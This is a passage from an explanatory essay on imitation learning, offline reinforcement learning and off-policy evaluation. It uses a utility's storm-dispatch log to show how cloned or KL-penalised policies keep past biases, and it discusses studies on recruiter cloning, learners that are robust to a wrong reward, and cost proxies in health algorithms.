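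The equivalent of the brake light might be a priority code that a clerk fills in after the dispatcher has assigned the crew. In the log, crews nearly always go to the job with the highest code. In a live storm, the codes are blank until the system has made its choice. An engineer who knows how the office works can remove the column, but the log may not show whether the code or the assignment came first.

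*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) suggests that a better target for copying is what the demonstrator would do if someone put them in a given situation. A log alone is usually not enough to determine this. De Haan and colleagues train a network that can work with any subset of the features, then identify the right subset by asking the expert about situations where the resulting policies disagree, or by trying the policies out.

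Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, study a harder case, in which something hidden causes the misleading correlation. A simulated robot ant must find its way through a maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. The wind also makes the goal harder to reach. If the imitator relies on the compass, it may learn to turn right whenever the compass points east, and it runs into walls when the wind changes.

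Across Tagor and colleagues' tasks, methods that didn't address the problem almost never succeeded, while the two new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. Simple cloning without the misleading readings reached 89% of the expert's rate in a medium maze, but only 71% in a large one, where small errors had longer to build up. They need a diagram of what causes what to know which readings to leave out. Their new methods also rely on practice in the simulator, which a utility can't replicate with real storms.

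Sometimes the demonstrators themselves have mistaken a correlate for a cause. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2025) models people who learn from records of other people's choices. In his main example, parents wonder whether chess will improve their children's maths. Chess has no effect, but the children who like it are exactly the ones who are good at maths. If earlier parents let only those children play, the record shows a perfect correlation between playing chess and being good at maths, and a parent who treats that correlation as causal will make an unwilling child play.

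As more parents do this, more children who are bad at maths play chess, and the correlation weakens. The process settles when the apparent benefit equals the loss from going against a child's taste. Suppose that 20% of children like chess and that this loss is half the value of being good at maths. By Spiegler's formulas, a quarter of the unwilling children end up playing, and the average loss per child is 0.1 times the value of being good at maths. If every parent had believed the original correlation, the average loss would have been 0.4 times that value.

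This protection can fail when parents adjust for different factors. When 20% of children like chess, the average loss cannot exceed 0.16 if some parents have more of the same data than others. It can approach 0.8 if parents look at different factors, as people who follow different experts might. Dispatchers who each rely on their own few indicators would be like these parents.

A clone of these parents would do worse than they do. In the settled state, 40% of children play chess, half of them willingly. The record does not include the children's tastes, so a sampling clone would assign chess to 40% of children at random. The average loss would rise from 0.1 to 0.22, because the clone would also stop many children who like chess from playing. The correlation between chess and maths would then disappear, and parents who looked at the new data would change their minds. The clone would keep assigning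 chess as before, because it does not use outcomes.

### A copy of a firm's recruiters

Li and colleagues also built a model to copy the firm's recruiters, but used it only for comparison. They trained it on 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict which applicants the recruiters would interview. Given one applicant the recruiters had interviewed and one they had not, it ranked the interviewed one higher 77% of the time.

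The copy's scores did not help predict which interviewed applicants the firm would eventually hire. If anything, applicants with higher scores were slightly less likely to be hired. The researchers had the copy and a model trained on hiring outcomes each select the top quarter, half or three quarters of the interviewed applicants. Among applicants selected by only one of the two, the firm had hired 5–7% of the copy's choices and 17–19% of the other model's.

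The copy probably did badly because it reproduced the recruiters' judgement fairly well, and that judgement had little to do with who would be hired. The recruiters are unlikely to have known something that the copy missed, because they never met the applicants and worked from largely the same standardised information as the model. Applicants who got past strict recruiters were also no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones, so the stricter recruiters did not seem to be better at judging applicants.

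The firm's staff also decide who is hired, and they may have biases of their own. Among 180 employees with performance ratings, those scored higher by the model that copies recruiters' decisions were less likely to get the top rating, but the sample is small and far from random. Even so, the result matters beyond this firm because Li and colleagues say screening software is commonly trained on recruiters' decisions.

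### Consistency

The best argument for copying people's decisions is that people are inconsistent, and a single copy would hold everyone to the same standard. The same firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th, after adjusting for the type, level and location of the job. Some applicants therefore missed an interview because of which recruiter read their application. Strict and lenient recruiters seemed to rank applicants in much the same order, so averaging their decisions would be a sensible compromise here.

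People also decide similar cases differently from one day to the next. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) cites research in which the weather, sports results and stock prices affected unrelated decisions. It also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that most human errors are better understood as random noise than as bias. If that is true of storm dispatchers, copying their usual choice could be better than relying on whoever is on duty.

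But a clone that samples its actions treats identical storms differently as often as the dispatchers did. To make it consistent, the engineers have to let it always take the most likely action, which raises A's share from 80% to 100%. If A's line feeds a water plant and the 200 choices of B were mistakes by tired dispatchers, the change is an improvement. If dispatchers chose B because they knew something that favored it, or because they thought it was B's turn, the change removes the only times when B came first.

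A policy applied consistently also repeats its mistakes. An applicant rejected by one recruiter might do better with another, but may lose that chance if both employers use the same screening system. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60% of Fortune 100 firms work with the same hiring analytics company. Similarly, a different dispatcher might treat residents of B better in the next storm, while the clone would treat them the same way again.

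Cowgill gives another reason to value the dispatchers' inconsistency. In his model, a biased screener sometimes picks a candidate of the less favoured type by chance, and each such pick is a small accidental experiment. Software trained on the outcomes can learn from enough of these experiments that the less favoured type does better, and so reduce the bias, but with too few it entrenches or worsens the bias. The 200 storms in which B came first are the utility's only evidence of how that order works out, and a clone does not use their outcomes.

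## How reward-based learning stays tied to past decisions

Suppose the utility finds out that its dispatchers have favoured district A for years and wants to correct this. It trains a new system on the same 1,000 logged choices by offline reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for sending the first crew to B and 0 for sending it to A. Unlike a clone, an offline learner uses the reward, and it would earn the most by starting in B every time. Whether it does so depends on how closely the engineers make it follow the logged choices, and they have good reasons to make it follow them quite closely.

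### Why untried actions are dangerous

An offline learner estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s, and favours actions with high estimates. The estimate rests on recorded results if dispatchers took the action often, but if nobody took it, the learner has to guess from other rows in the log.

Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but these errors don't cancel out, because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that ten untried repair orders are all worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and with 100 untried orders it will be about 2.5. The learner therefore greatly overestimates the order it picks, and it can't correct the estimate because it can't try the order out. In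 a long storm, the error also spreads to earlier decisions, because the estimated value of an early decision includes the highest estimated value of the decisions after it.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the usual restraints from a learner that practises in a simulation built from the log. When they cut the practice runs short, the learner had to rely more on its own value estimates, which rose far above the rewards it achieved. Under the strictest cut-off, its scores fell to almost zero on 16 datasets.

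### Penalties, exclusions and pessimism

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes most offline methods as maximising the estimated reward minus a penalty for departing from the logged decisions. Engineers can apply this penalty in several ways, and the choice matters for district B.

One way is to penalise the distance between the learned policy π and the behaviour policy π_β. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

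KL(π‖π_β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_β(a)),

which is zero if the two policies are the same. In the two-district log, a policy that always starts in B has a divergence of 1.61. A policy that always starts in A has a divergence of only 0.22, and so does one that splits its choices evenly. By this measure, treating the districts equally is as large a departure from past practice as never starting in B again.

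Engineers can also exclude rare actions and have the policy choose the action with the highest reward among the rest, but a small change in the cut-off can then reverse the policy. If they exclude any action that dispatchers took less than 10% of the time, B stays available, and a policy trained on the corrected reward sends the first crew there in every storm. If the cut-off is 25%, B is excluded and the policy always sends the crew to A, whatever the reward.

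A third method lowers the estimated value of each action, with a larger deduction when the log contains less evidence about it. The deduction could be c/√n, for example, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log and c sets the degree of pessimism. With c = 1, the deduction is 0.035 for A and 0.071 for B. The difference is much smaller than the reward of 1, so the system starts in B. It would prefer A only if c were above 28. If dispatchers had started in B only twice in 1,000 storms, a c of 1.5 would be enough to make the system prefer A.

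These methods also respond differently to a longer log. With ten times as many rows in the same proportions, the pessimistic deductions shrink by about two thirds, because the utility knows more about both actions. The divergence stays the same because it measures how unusual a choice is, and B is as unusual as before, even though the utility knows more about what happens when a crew starts there.

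### The hidden term in the reward

Suppose the engineers choose the penalty on distance. In each situation, the system maximises

E[Q(s, a)] − λ·KL(π‖π_β),

where E is the average over the actions that π takes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the best policy a small shift of probability from one action to another brings no gain. This means that Q(s, a) − λ ln(π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)) must have the same value for every action. Solving for π gives

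π(a|s) = π_β(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for each situation in a sequence of decisions. The system starts from the dispatchers' probabilities and tilts them towards actions with higher reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, it returns the dispatchers' probabilities unchanged, which makes it a clone.

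*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Splitting the logarithm in the penalty shows what the system is really maximising:

E[Q(s, a) + λ ln π_β(a|s)] + λ·H(π).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. The entropy term treats all actions alike, but the term λ ln π_β(a|s) rewards the policy for doing what the dispatchers usually did. In the example, this reward is λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ, larger for A than for B. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses the same split for a learner that must stay close to a guide.

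The table shows the resulting probability of starting in A. The middle column uses the corrected reward, and the last two show what would happen if the engineers set no reward or rewarded A by mistake.

| λ | Hidden advantage of A | Reward of 1 for B | No reward | Reward of 1 for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

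The system is more likely to choose B than A only if the hidden advantage of A is less than 1, which requires λ to be below 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. Above that value, the corrected reward makes A less likely than before, but still more likely than B. The utility would probably have the system always take the likeliest action. In that case, at λ = 1 the crew would start in A in every storm, whereas the dispatchers, whose bias the utility wanted to correct, started in B one time in five. The system would also choose A every time with no reward or with the reward reversed.

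The more consistently the dispatchers chose A, the larger the reward needed to make B the more likely choice. If they had chosen A 99% of the time, the reward for B would have to exceed 4.6 at λ = 1. If they had never chosen B, no finite reward would be enough.

Only the ratio of Q to λ matters in the formula, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ. The strength of a reward of 1 for B therefore depends on λ, and a utility that announced the reward without λ would tell the public very little. In practice, the scale of the reward can also matter for other reasons. *TROFI* (2025) rescaled the correct reward for a simulated running robot, which shouldn't change the best policy. The trained policy improved, apparently because the new values were easier to learn.

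The term λ ln π_β is arguably a hidden objective, even though the engineers deliberately wrote the penalty into the code. They intended the penalty to keep the system away from unreliable guesses, and they may never have asked what it rewards in this particular log. The term can also be hard to detect in the finished system's behavior. At λ = 1 the crew starts in A 60% of the time, and on MacDermott and colleagues' measure "A first" scores only 0.02 as a description of that policy, compared with 0.19 for the dispatchers. The term still pushes the policy towards A, but the reward for B mostly cancels this effect, which would return in full if someone removed the reward.

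One reason to keep the penalty term is that the dispatchers' habit may reflect something the log doesn't record, such as a water plant on A's line. But it preserves a habit just as strongly when the habit comes from prejudice. The simplest remedy is to lower λ, which is fairly safe here because the log has 200 cases of starting in B. However, engineers often use one λ for every situation, and a value low enough to let the system depart from a common habit may be too low for rare faults, where its estimates are mostly guesses.

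Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to give answers that people prefer while penalising its distance from an earlier version. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that, with two possible answers, the earlier model's bias carries over even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with others of the same family doesn't remove the bias. In their tests, the earlier model often gave one of the two answers nearly all the probability.

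Their alternative uses the earlier model only to identify reasonably likely answers, and rewards entropy among those answers instead of closeness to the earlier model. This moved two models 29% and 41% closer to the preferences encoded in the reward, though their text became somewhat less predictable. In the two-district example, the same change would lower the probability of starting in A to 0.27 at λ = 1. The method works only for actions that appear often enough in the log to count as reasonably likely.

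### Training on the wrong reward

If a log can override a good reward, it might also protect a system from a bad one. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the true reward in each dataset with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative. Of the five algorithms they used, ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular in practice, and the Decision Transformer predicts actions from a target reward instead of maximising reward. They trained about 16,000 systems, including tuning runs, on simulated walking robots and robot arms.

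One of the robots is a hopper, a single leg that should move forward quickly without falling over. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, the behaviour recorded in one mediocre dataset scored 44 and a clone scored 53. ATAC scored 85 with the true reward, 94 with zero reward, 92 with random rewards and 92 with the negated reward, which penalises the hopper for moving forward and staying upright. The hopper stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps with the negated reward, compared with 808 with the true reward.

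A small grid world shows how this can happen. The learner should reach a key and avoid lava. In the log, a run that touches lava ends at once, a run that wanders ends when time runs out, and a run that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The learner applies a pessimistic deduction of the c/√n kind and assumes the worst about whatever the log doesn't show, so if a run stops early, the missing steps count as the worst possible outcome. The learner therefore rates touching lava very low even when the reward for it is positive, and it heads for the key under all three wrong rewards. A clone trained on the same runs fails because it copies the wandering along with the successes.

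Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, although what the learner preserves is its place within the record. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise the reward in the data, subject to never reaching a situation and action that the log does not contain.

This constraint follows from the pessimism without being written into the algorithm, and it applies to all later situations as well as the current one. An action that is common in the log can still violate the constraint if it leads to a situation the log doesn't cover. A cloned policy can end up in such situations because it is based only on which action was usual in the current situation.

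Staying within the log is useful only if the log has what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. To test for this, one could take a set of possible rewards, find the policies that solve the constrained problem for each, and score the worst of these policies by the true reward. If even that policy does nearly as well as the best possible one, the log has a strong positive bias. The hopper's log has this bias because recording stopped when the hopper fell, so the long runs are the good ones. A perfect expert's log has it too, because a policy can stay within that log only by acting like the expert. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (2023), a workshop version of the work, calls this a human bias, since people decide who may collect the data and when to intervene.

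The main theorem is that if the log has a positive bias and contains what the best policy would do, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will do nearly as well as the best policy, even with a wrong reward. The researchers call such learning doubly robust because it needs either the right reward or the right kind of log.

This protection failed in some of the experiments. Another robot, the half-cheetah, always runs for 1,000 steps, so the length of a run does not indicate its quality. On a half-cheetah dataset that mixes mediocre and expert runs, ATAC scored 92 with the true reward but between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones, well below the clone's 68. CQL's scores often dropped sharply with the wrong rewards. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, it scored 81 with the true reward and less than 15 with each wrong one, while a clone scored 68.

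Some of the researchers' choices helped the wrong rewards succeed. For each dataset and reward, they tested up to four settings of an algorithm on the real task and kept the best. A utility with a wrong reward would have no such check. They also removed the final step of each fall from the walking data, so that a fall looked like the point where the record stopped instead of a normal ending. In the robot-arm tasks, they marked each success as a permanent end state, and they note that without this change the original tasks would generally have had no positive bias. These choices don't undermine the theorem, but they mean that a log has to be arranged in a particular way before its gaps lead a policy toward useful behavior.

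### More than imitation

The simplest explanation of these results would be that offline learners essentially clone the behavior in their logs. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reported the same insensitivity to reward before the survival instinct was named. On many standard tasks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant worked as well as using the true reward, or better. The first version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), attributes this to the similarity between offline learning and cloning.

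That explanation fits logs from experts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) likewise says that offline learners largely ignore the reward when every demonstration comes from an expert. But the explanation doesn't fit the mediocre hopper data, where ATAC with zero reward scored 94 and the clone scored 53. It also doesn't fit ATAC's performance with the true reward. On a dataset of varied hopper runs with an average score of 15, ATAC scored 102 by combining good parts of different runs.

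Shin and colleagues give an even clearer example. Their data came from a simulated robot that travelled between random points on a grid. People compared short clips of its movements and preferred those that fitted an anticlockwise orbit. The researchers inferred a reward from these comparisons, and an offline learner used it to produce a continuous orbit, even though no run in the log contained a complete one. The log contained short movements in many directions, and the learner used the reward to join them into an orbit.

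Offline learning can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, provided that the log contains the pieces. If only one way of behaving stays within the log, every reward leads to it. The reward matters more when there are many, and a wrong one can then hurt performance badly. In the varied hopper data, ATAC's score fell from 102 to 48 when the researchers negated the reward. Li and colleagues point out that varied data, usually considered an advantage, can hurt when nobody has a good reward.

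Later work supports this dependence on the data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* includes training with zero reward as a control. On most of its tasks, zero reward gives the lowest score and the true reward gives the highest. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trained systems to brake for pedestrians. A simple reward-labelling method was good enough in easy settings, but the systems needed more meaningful rewards when something hid the pedestrian from view. Among the algorithms tested, IQL benefited most from better labels, while Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization tended to learn more aggressive driving.

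### When the record is the problem

The same property that lets the hopper perform well despite a wrong reward can also preserve an unjust practice after the reward is corrected. Li and colleagues warn that if a log's bias runs against what the user wants, even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. They add that offline learning may inherit racial and gender biases from data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward would not easily correct them. They infer this from their theory. Their experiments all used simulated robots, so they don't measure how much social bias survives.

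The theory also covers fewer cases than the warning. Both actions occur in the two-district log, so the constraint excludes neither. A learner constrained only to actions in the log would follow the corrected reward and start in B. If the dispatchers had started in A all 1,000 times, the same learner would start in A under any reward. The theorem therefore explains why a system can't adopt a practice missing from its log. If a practice is merely uncommon, the penalty on distance discourages the system from adopting it, and the engineers can adjust that penalty.

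Gaps in record-keeping can have the same effect even when the dispatchers have no preference. Suppose the log covers ten hours of work when the first crew starts in A, but only one hour when it starts in B, because contractors take over there and keep their own records. The reward for each hour can range from −1 to 1, and the utility gives 1 for starting in B and 0 for everything else. A learner that assigns the lowest possible reward to each missing hour values a start in B at 1 − 9 = −8, and a start in A at 0. It will avoid B because the records for B are incomplete, even if every row in the log is accurate.

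A better reward cannot repair such gaps. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) divides a learned policy's shortfall into one part caused by uncertainty about the reward and another caused by the offline data. Better labels reduce only the first. If a utility spent a year consulting residents about its priorities and then trained a policy on the old log, it could be reducing the part that contributed less to the shortfall.

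Reweighting the rows can help if the desired practice is in the log but rare. Hong and colleagues found that when poor runs dominate a dataset, leading offline methods barely improve on the dataset's average. Their example is a driving log with many average drivers and few very good ones. They give more weight to the rows that a better policy would have produced, so that the penalty keeps the learner close to those rows. This improved results across 72 unbalanced datasets. If the utility counted each start in B four times, the reference policy would become an even split. With the corrected reward and λ = 1, the probability of starting in A would then be 0.27 instead of 0.60. The method relies on the reward to identify the better rows, so it strengthens whatever the reward favours, including anything it favours by mistake.

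Engineers can also use this constraint by deleting the rows they don't want the system to repeat. Li and colleagues removed all unsafe steps from 16 datasets and trained ordinary offline learners on the rest. The learners performed comparably to specialised safety methods, but one of them, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit on only about half of the tasks. The remaining rows may not contain a workable alternative to the deleted practice. If a utility deleted every start in A, for example, its system could start only in B, even when the hospital was in A.

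### Learners that test their guesses

Some newer methods drop the deliberate pessimism. Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two slot machines. The log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. They train 100 models on the log, and the models' predictions are similar for the first machine but vary widely for the second. A learner with a large enough penalty for this variation always plays the first machine, even if the second is much better. Their learner instead treats the models as a range of possibilities, tries the second machine a few times after deployment, and then settles on whichever pays more. If the second machine is worse, the learner loses a little reward during those trials.

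The full version of this method, NEUBAY, set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with mediocre but reasonably varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and little variety. Adding a strong penalty for uncertainty lowered its average score on one group of walking tasks from 80 to 57, but some penalty raised its score on the mediocre hopper dataset from 54 to 106. Pessimism is therefore not always necessary, but dropping it everywhere still lowers performance on some datasets.

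A dispatch system of this kind could learn that starting in B works well even if no dispatcher had ever done it. It would learn this by experimenting during real storms, while residents waited for power, and would need to receive the results in time to change its behaviour. It would also score those results by the outcome the utility records. If that outcome is homes restored per hour, starting in either district scores the same, and the experiment would not lead the system to change the order.

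## Off-policy evaluation and the outcomes a log records

Before the utility deploys a system that starts in district B, it can use off-policy evaluation to estimate from its log how well the system would perform. When a policy departs from the dispatchers' habits, the estimate depends on choices they rarely made.

Suppose the log's score for each choice is "calls closed", the number of outage calls that the first repair resolves. The score averages 10 when the crew starts in A and 6 when it starts in B, so the dispatchers' policy averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 per storm. The utility wants to know the average for a policy that always starts in B.

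### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling gives each record a weight that reflects how much more or less often the new policy would have made the same choice. For a log of n records, the estimate is

V̂_IS = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_β(aᵢ | sᵢ)] rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the score in record i. For the always-B policy, the 800 records that start in A have a weight of 0, and the 200 that start in B have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is 200 × 5 × 6 / 1,000 = 6.

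This estimate is correct on average if the analyst knows how likely the dispatchers were to choose each action, if they sometimes chose each action the new policy would take, and if no unrecorded information affected both their choices and the scores. A recommendation system can be designed to meet these conditions, but a log of human decisions may meet none of them.

The estimate here is correct but misleading. The always-B policy would close six calls with its first repair, but either repair restores 100 homes. The scores differ only because B's residents call less. An engineer who ranked policies by this score would put always-A first, with 10, and always-B last, and a longer log would only make the engineer more confident in that ranking.

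### Adding a model of the outcome

An analyst can also fit a model r̂(s, a) that predicts the score of each action, and average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method. Its estimates vary less from one log to the next than those of importance sampling, but any error in the model goes straight into the result. They combine the two approaches in the doubly robust estimator,

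V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ { r̂(sᵢ, π) + [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π̂_β(aᵢ | sᵢ)] (rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

Here r̂(s, π) is the model's average prediction for the actions π would take, and π̂_β is the analyst's estimate of the dispatchers' policy. The calculation corrects the model's prediction using the reweighted records.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a score of 8 for starting in B. The correction is 200 × 5 × (6 − 8) / 1,000 = −2, which brings the estimate back to 6. If the model is right but the analyst thinks the dispatchers chose B 25% of the time, the weights are 4. Importance sampling then gives 4.8, while the doubly robust estimate is still 6 because there is no model error to correct. If both the model and the weights are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is 6.4. Dudík and colleagues prove that its bias is the average product of the two errors. Here the model is off by 2 and the true probability is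 a fifth below the assumed one, so the estimate is off by 0.4. The model alone would be off by 2, and importance sampling alone by 1.2.

The doubly robust estimate also varies less from log to log than importance sampling if the model is reasonably good. If another log of 1,000 storms happened to contain 220 starts in B, importance sampling with the correct weights would give 6.6. The doubly robust estimate would be 5.8, even with the model that predicts 8.

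Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine standard classification datasets. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome for each example, and repeated this 500 times. The direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimates had smaller errors than importance sampling. But the researchers set the selection probabilities themselves, so they didn't have to estimate a human policy. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) covers the case where the past policy has to be estimated, and proves that its estimator converges to the right value if either the model of that policy or the model of the outcome has the correct form.

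Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that if engineers use the same records to choose a policy and to evaluate it, the estimate is no longer unbiased. So the utility would have to set aside part of its log for evaluation before training.

### Information the dispatchers had

In the hospital version of the example, dispatchers always started in A when its line served a hospital, so all 200 starts in B came from the 400 storms without one. Suppose that starting in B scores −20 when it leaves a hospital waiting. The always-B policy is then worth 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 6 = −9.6. If the log has no hospital column, the estimate is still 6, because no dispatcher ever left a hospital waiting and so no record contains a score of −20. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because its model is fitted to the same 200 records.

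Adding the column would show that dispatchers never chose B in the 600 hospital storms. The log therefore has no support for always-B in those storms, and the utility still could not recover the figure of −9.6. An analyst who applied the formula anyway would get 2.4, because the formula gives the 200 starts in B a weight of 2 and in effect scores the hospital storms as zero. But the column would let the utility evaluate a more cautious policy, which starts in B unless A's line serves a hospital, because the log has records of every choice that policy would make. If starts in A score 10 with or without a hospital, the policy is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4.

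Statisticians call the hospital a confounder because it influences both the decision and the result. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical example. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analyst who ignores how sick they were may conclude that the treatment kills them. No statistical test can verify that a dataset includes every confounder, so the researchers recommend asking clinicians which ones are missing.

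### Long runs of choices

For a long storm, an analyst may have to evaluate whole sequences of choices. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its choices. Five consecutive starts in B have a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125 and, at the dispatchers' rate, occur in only 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of five-choice runs.

The utility's 1,000 choices make up 200 such runs. There is a 94% chance that no run consists entirely of starts in B, which would make the estimate for always-B zero. If there is exactly one, the estimate is 3,125 × 30 / 200, or about 469, but the true total for five choices is 30. The estimates would average 30 over many logs, but the utility has only one log. It can evaluate always-A much more easily, since about a third of the runs match that policy, each with a weight of only 3.05.

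It is therefore hardest to show that a policy is good when it differs most from past practice. If each start in B really scored 20, always-B would be worth twice as much as always-A, but a comparison by importance sampling would still favor always-A in 94% of logs. Offline learning algorithms are often designed to estimate the value of rare actions pessimistically, and importance sampling can put the same actions at a disadvantage even though it isn't designed to.

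In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call a selection method unfair if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one. In one of their examples, a policy can take a small reward at once or keep going for a larger one. With 1,000 logged runs, importance sampling picked the short-sighted policy about 60% of the time. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, picked it about 95% of the time. Its estimates vary less from log to log but have some bias.

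They also prove that importance sampling is fair if the largest weights are small enough relative to the difference between the policies. In practice, this condition favours policies close to the logged one. Doubly robust estimates have a similar limitation. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021), their variance depends largely on how similar the new policy is to past assignments.

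One solution is to move in small steps. If the utility considered starting in B 30% of the time instead of 20%, five starts in B would have a weight of only 7.6. It could adopt that policy, collect a new log and take another step. This would make each estimate more reliable, but B's residents would keep waiting longer until the policy had changed enough.

### One average for two districts

Even a perfectly accurate average can hide what happens to a particular group. The table shows the true results for four policies when each repair takes an hour.

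| Policy | Calls closed by the first repair | Average wait, all homes (hours) | Average wait in A | Average wait in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Dispatchers (80% A) | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Even split | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always B | 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the utility replaced the dispatchers with always-A, calls closed would rise by 0.8 and the average wait would stay the same. Neither overall average would show that B's residents were waiting 12 minutes longer on average.

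Analysts can avoid this by treating each group's wait as a separate outcome and applying the estimators to each. They have to decide in advance which groups to compare, and the log must identify those groups. Small groups have fewer records, so their estimates are less certain. A utility might have enough data to show that a policy is good on average but not enough to show how it affects one village.

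### Ranges instead of single estimates

When analysts can't rule out unrecorded information, they can report a range of values. Suppose the log has no hospital column, but the utility is confident that starts in B average between −20 and 10 in any set of storms. The log shows an average of 6 in the 200 storms where dispatchers started in B. In the other 800, starting in B could have averaged anything from −20 to 10. Always-B is then worth at least 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14.8 and at most 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2. This range is wide, but it includes the true value of −9.6.

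Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible values. If q is the share of storms in which the hospital would have to wait, and starting in B would average 6 in the others, always-B is worth 6 − 26q. If maps showed that q was at most 10%, the value would be between 3.4 and 6. With the true share of 60%, it is −9.6. This calculation is called a sensitivity analysis because it shows how much the answer depends on something we can't learn from the log.

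Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend this kind of reasoning in a *Nature* article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The article's example is a model of jury trials in which nobody can measure the jurors' racism. Researchers can still work out how the estimated effect of good legal representation changes with different levels of racism, and simulate the worst case.

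Other methods assume a limit on how much hidden information could have shifted the dispatchers' odds of choosing B, then find the highest and lowest estimates possible by reweighting the records within that limit. In this example, that range would miss the danger, because the hospital never had to wait in any of the 200 starts in B, and no reweighting of them can produce a score as low as −9.6. The utility needs a limit on how bad the outcomes it has never seen could be, and that limit has to come from people who know what happens when a hospital loses power.

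A range is most useful when even its lower end is better than current practice, because the utility can then adopt the new policy with some confidence. But if the score is calls closed, the range only bounds how many calls are closed and doesn't show that this number is a poor measure of how well the utility serves B.

### Medical costs as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem in software that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra support, such as dedicated nurses. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a measure of those needs, and did not use race as an input.

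The risk score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' averaged $4,995. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers cite barriers to care and differences in how doctors treat Black patients as likely reasons. In a simulation that removed the health gap between Black and white patients with the same score, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

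An audit comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have shown little wrong, just as an audit of calls closed would show that B-first choices score 6. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem because they had medical records as well as bills. A count of diagnosed conditions could miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

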